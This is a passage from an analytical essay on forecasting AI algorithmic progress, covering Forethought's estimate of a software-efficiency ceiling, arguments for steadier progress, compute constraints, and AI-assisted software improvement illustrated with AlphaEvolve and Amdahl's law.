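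Algorithmic progress is harder to forecast if a few changes produced most of the past decade's gain, because continuing at that decade's average rate would depend heavily on finding another such change. It is also harder to forecast if the gains grow with scale, because a slower increase in training computation would then slow measured progress, even if researchers kept finding new methods at the same rate.

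### Forethought's estimate of a ceiling

Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could still become about 13 orders of magnitude more efficient, with a range of 9 to 17. The estimate appears in the same Forethought note as their energy limit for chips. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods and data.

The first part compares a future AI model with a human brain, again using 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues assume that training GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote in February 2025, would take 10^29 FLOP. They base this on the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 being as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the brain would learn with 100,000 times less computation, a difference of 5 orders of magnitude.

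All three inputs are uncertain. The brain's computation could be 100 times lower or higher, which would put the lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP and the first part between 3 and 7 orders of magnitude. The figure for GPT-6 is extrapolated from two earlier steps. The assumption of equal usefulness is a guess, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the model's operations might be more or less useful than the brain's. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped how the brain learns.

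The second part is the room for improvement beyond the brain, which they estimate at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. They argue that people spend little of their time on focused study, that much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and that the brain gets too little experience for its size. The brain's methods could probably improve too, because evolution searches blindly and works within biological constraints, and because people differ widely in ability.

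These are reasons to expect some improvement, but they do not determine how much. The note takes its range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude from work by Davidson that it lists as forthcoming, and does not show the calculation. This component accounts for more than half of the central estimate and all of the stated uncertainty. Including the uncertainty about the brain's computation would widen the overall range from 9–17 to 7–19 orders of magnitude.

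| Step | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 to the human brain | 5 | Extrapolated training run, uncertain brain estimate, assumed equal usefulness |
| Better data and methods than the brain's | 4 to 12 | Davidson's forthcoming work |
| Total | 9 to 17 | Sum |

The human brain shows that a physical system can acquire human skills with roughly the computation of a human brain, whatever that amount is, so the first part of the estimate has some evidence behind it. The second part has no comparable evidence, because no known system learns those skills with a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation, though nobody has proved that such a system is impossible.

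Even if we knew the exact ceiling, we could not predict when algorithms would reach it. Thirteen orders of magnitude of progress would take 27 years at a 3-fold improvement per year, but only about 7 years at a 60-fold improvement. Davidson and colleagues also expect that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches the ceiling.

### The case for more regular progress

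Progress in a whole field can be steadier than progress on a single problem. Moore's law depended on many separate inventions in lenses, materials and circuit design, few of which arrived on schedule. Training a language model likewise depends on network structure, choice of data, the rule for updating weights, numerical precision and code. If many small improvements arrive each year, good and bad luck largely cancel out.

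How much this helps depends on the size of the improvements. Suppose one field averages 100 improvements a year, each of 1%. Its total gain over five years would usually be between 116-fold and 180-fold. Another field makes one 145-fold improvement every five years on average, at random times. Its long-run growth is almost the same, but over any five years it has a 37% chance of no gain and a 26% chance of a gain of at least 21,000-fold. Results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that language models were closer to the second field, at least between 2012 and 2023.

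The supply of computing power may also affect the pace of algorithmic progress. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, compared six areas of computing in 2013 and found that algorithmic gains were roughly half as large as hardware gains or equal to them. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to test most of them. As hardware improves, they can test more ideas, and some of the new methods outperform the old ones.

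If this explanation is right, parallel algorithms should keep improving while sequential ones slow down, because most hardware gains since clock rates stalled have come from parallel processing. The explanation also fits the evidence that transformers show their full advantage only in large training runs. If computing power for experiments is the main constraint on algorithmic progress, forecasts of that progress could be about as reliable as forecasts of how much computing power researchers will have.

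Diminishing returns could also make progress smoother. As easy improvements run out, each new one takes more researchers and larger experiments, so a steadily growing field may improve at a fairly steady rate. Limited data could have a similar effect, because once developers have used most of the good text available, methods that need more will bring smaller gains until someone finds another source.

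All of these arguments assume that people continue to do most of the research. Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces their successors. This could make progress faster than any past trend suggests, but the gain depends on how much of the work AI systems can speed up and how much still has to wait for experiments.

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix-multiplication routine used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took only about 5% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than 5%. A larger gain would require improvements to many other parts of the training program, or a method that needs less training.
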